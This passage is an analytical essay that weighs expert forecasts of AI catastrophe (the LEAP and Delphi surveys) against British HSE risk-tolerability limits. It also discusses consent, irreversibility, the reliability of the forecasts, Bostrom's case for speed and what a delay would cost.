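The same forecast can look very different depending on the standard used to judge it. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) compares AI with commercial aviation, which kills about 150 people a year. Four thousand times as many deaths would be 600,000 a year, an annual risk of about 0.7 in 10,000 for each person on Earth, which is still within HSE's upper limit.

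### A broader survey of AI risks

LEAP's catastrophe forecasts cover only enormous death tolls. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about a much wider range of harm. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

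For each of 24 risks, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of people rating each one ranged from 34 to 163. On average, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments took no new precautions. These were the five with the highest expected severity:

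| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with no new precautions | With practical, cost-effective precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% |

"Competitive dynamics" means a race in which developers or countries hurry and release unsafe systems. In the experts' estimates, precautions reduced this risk by more than half, which suggests that they considered the race relatively treatable. Saeri and colleagues caution that higher risks have more room to fall, but that can't be the whole explanation, since centralisation of power started higher and fell by less.

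The percentages are easy to misread because the definition of catastrophe is broad enough to include both more than a million deaths and losses above $100 billion in which nobody dies. MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap* lists further examples, such as authoritarian lock-in and environmental devastation across a continent. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported the result as a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions", and left out the financial and political thresholds. The 18 percentages also can't be added together, because one disaster could count under several headings.

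Even allowing for the definition, the Delphi panel seems more pessimistic than LEAP's. LEAP's experts gave at most a one-in-four chance that by 2031 AI would cause an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, a mostly easier threshold to meet. The Delphi panel put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone nearly as high. Its members specialised in AI risk, some had volunteered, and only a fifth of those invited directly or through colleagues completed the survey. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such experts may be unusually worried and have no proven record as forecasters.

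They also write that many risk frameworks would consider a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable". HSE's limit for individuals doesn't clearly support this. If the catastrophe killed a million people, each person's risk of dying in it would be about 2 in a million a year. The test for mass accidents supports it much more strongly, because a 10% chance over five years is about 1 in 50 a year.

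### The people exposed and the people responsible

The Delphi experts also rated seven groups on how vulnerable they are to each risk and how responsible they are for addressing it. AI users and people affected by AI mostly scored 4 or 5 out of 5 for vulnerability, but the affected people scored only 2 or 3 for responsibility. General-purpose AI developers scored 4 or 5 for responsibility, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies. Developers usually scored 3 or 4 for vulnerability, which came more from lawsuits, reputational damage and regulation than from direct harm.

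This division is normal. Airline passengers can't inspect the engines, so manufacturers and regulators have to. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* explains that other dangerous industries manage this with mandatory standards, enforcement and legal liability, which are new or missing for AI. Without them, a developer that takes extra care pays the whole cost, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Human extinction is a partial exception, because the developer's executives would die too. But they would gain far more than most people if AI development went well, so they still have reason to accept a bigger risk than the public would choose.

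### Consent and irreversibility

HSE allows workers to face a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times the limit for the public. One justification is that workers are paid and can leave, while someone living beside a chemical plant may have had no say in the risk. Nobody can opt out of a global AI catastrophe, and most of the people it would kill can't vote in the countries where the leading companies are based.

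In the survey that Noetel describes, half of 933 Australians would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. Eighty percent would support a ten-year delay in advanced AI to cut the risk from 5% to 0.5%. Respondents gave up nothing by agreeing to a hypothetical delay, and Noetel, who also worked on the Delphi study, favours regulation. But the answers are at least a reason to doubt that the public has consented to the present level of risk.

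Modern life would be impossible if every risk required everyone's consent, since no power station could get it. Elected governments accept such risks on people's behalf. This is a good reason to go without individual consent when a government has examined a risk and decided to allow it, but a weaker one when a few companies make most of the decisions.

The argument from irreversibility is that societies learn from disasters by writing better rules, which nobody could do after human extinction. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, for example, Britain introduced licences for companies that run adventure activities. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) demands stricter precautions when harm would be irreversible or affect future generations, and it does not treat a lack of evidence of risk as proof of safety. It also accepts that planning for the worst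 case can exaggerate dangers, alarm people needlessly and waste money.

### Whether the probabilities are good enough to use

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should ignore these forecasts. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and scientists can estimate the risk of a huge asteroid impact from thousands of small ones. Nobody has comparable data or a reliable theory for extinction by AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor consider the forecasts guesses.

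A forecaster's good record doesn't solve this problem. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who is just as good but never gives a figure below 1%. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell with confidence which is better. So a forecaster could overestimate one-in-a-million dangers by a factor of 10,000 without anyone noticing.

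This is a strong reason not to treat 5% as a measurement, and it means the forecasts could be wrong by much more than the factor of ten in the table. But the same lack of data prevents anyone from showing that the risk is below 1 in a million. The main disagreement is about who has the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor place it on people who want to restrict AI, because a government shouldn't limit freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. HSE mostly places it on whoever creates the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor's rule is sensible for ordinary software, but HSE's seems more suitable for a technology whose own makers warn that it could kill everyone.

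Their essay also asserts that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. As one reader replied, this prediction is uncertain too and has no better data behind it. The essay does support policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible.

They are also right to distrust arguments that multiply a tiny probability by an almost infinite loss, since these can justify nearly anything. The comparison with HSE's limits doesn't rely on such an argument, because it gives no weight to future generations and 2 in 10,000 a year is not tiny by the standards of industrial safety.

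### What delay would cost

People also die for lack of better technology. Tuberculosis, HIV and malaria killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. In LEAP's Wave 10, the median expert expected them to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if AI progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow. By these forecasts, rapid progress would save about 1.15 million more lives in 2050 than slow progress, from these diseases alone.

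The panel's catastrophe forecasts imply a loss of similar size. In those forecasts, rapid progress adds four percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe by 2050. If a catastrophe would kill 820 million people, that is about 33 million expected deaths, or 1.3 million a year. Counting other medical advances would increase the benefits, and the loss would be greater if a catastrophe killed more than 10% of people. The Forecasting Research Institute also reports that experts expected rapid progress to bring smaller economic gains to developing countries than to rich ones, and to leave life satisfaction almost unchanged.

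Governments can revisit the choice between rapid and slow progress over time. Suppose a year of extra testing delayed the benefits by a year, and 1.15 million people died as a result. The testing would still save lives on balance if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe that would kill 820 million people by more than 0.14 percentage points, for example from 5% to 4.85%.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) makes a much bolder case for speed. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness, because about 170,000 people already die every day. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence would extend that to about 1,400 years by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than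 40, which is true for any x below 97%.

The result depends on the assumed 1,400 years of life. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest worthwhile risk would be 33%. Even on Bostrom's generous assumptions, a modest delay is easy to justify. About 62 million people die each year, or 0.76% of the population, so waiting a year is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of extinction by about three-quarters of a percentage point.

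In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best course is often to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely, while researchers test the real system. His argument is therefore mainly against a permanent ban. The weakness of a late pause is that it would come when the race was fiercest, with rivals perhaps only a few months behind.

The surgery comparison also leaves out consent, since a surgeon asks the patient first. By Bostrom's arithmetic, a 1% risk of death is well worth taking for 20 more years of life, yet half of the Australians refused something close to that. People also differ in what they stand to gain, because the old and the sick can't wait as long as the young. Even so, the Swedish statistician Olle Häggström, who was 58 when he wrote *Full speed ahead*, says in it that he finds the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.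 In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic objected that the calculation assumes away almost every moral and practical problem. Bostrom replied that it covers only the interests of people alive today and is not his overall view.

### Surer harms

*Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues that long-range forecasts of extinction distract from harms people can observe now. Cybercrime is one example. Victims reported losses of nearly $21 billion to the FBI in 2025, about twice as much as in 2022. The median LEAP expert expected reported losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

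Experiments have found little sign that this happens to individual readers. But governments have limited money and inspectors, so the objection is strongest against measures that would help only in an extreme scenario. A slower race would probably reduce both kinds of danger, since the experts expected more cybercrime and more catastrophes if AI advances quickly.

### Private anxiety and public safeguards

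A risk of 2 in 10,000 a year adds about 2% to the average person's annual chance of dying. That is a poor reason for anxiety, especially since worrying does nothing to reduce the risk. People who don't worry about AI can still want someone to inspect it, just as passengers who are relaxed about flying still want someone to check the engines.

The same risk matters much more to a government, because it applies to everyone at once. In a country of 70 million people, a risk of 2 in 10,000 a year means an average of 14,000 deaths a year. When weighing the cost of safety measures, HSE values preventing one death at about £1 million in 2001 prices, and more for risks that people particularly dread. Removing the risk would therefore be worth at least £14 billion a year. If progress is slow and the forecasts are also ten times too high, it would be worth about £280 million a year, so a safeguard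 that removed a tenth of the risk would justify spending about £28 million a year. A country like Britain could remove only part of the risk by itself, because most of the leading developers are in the United States and China.
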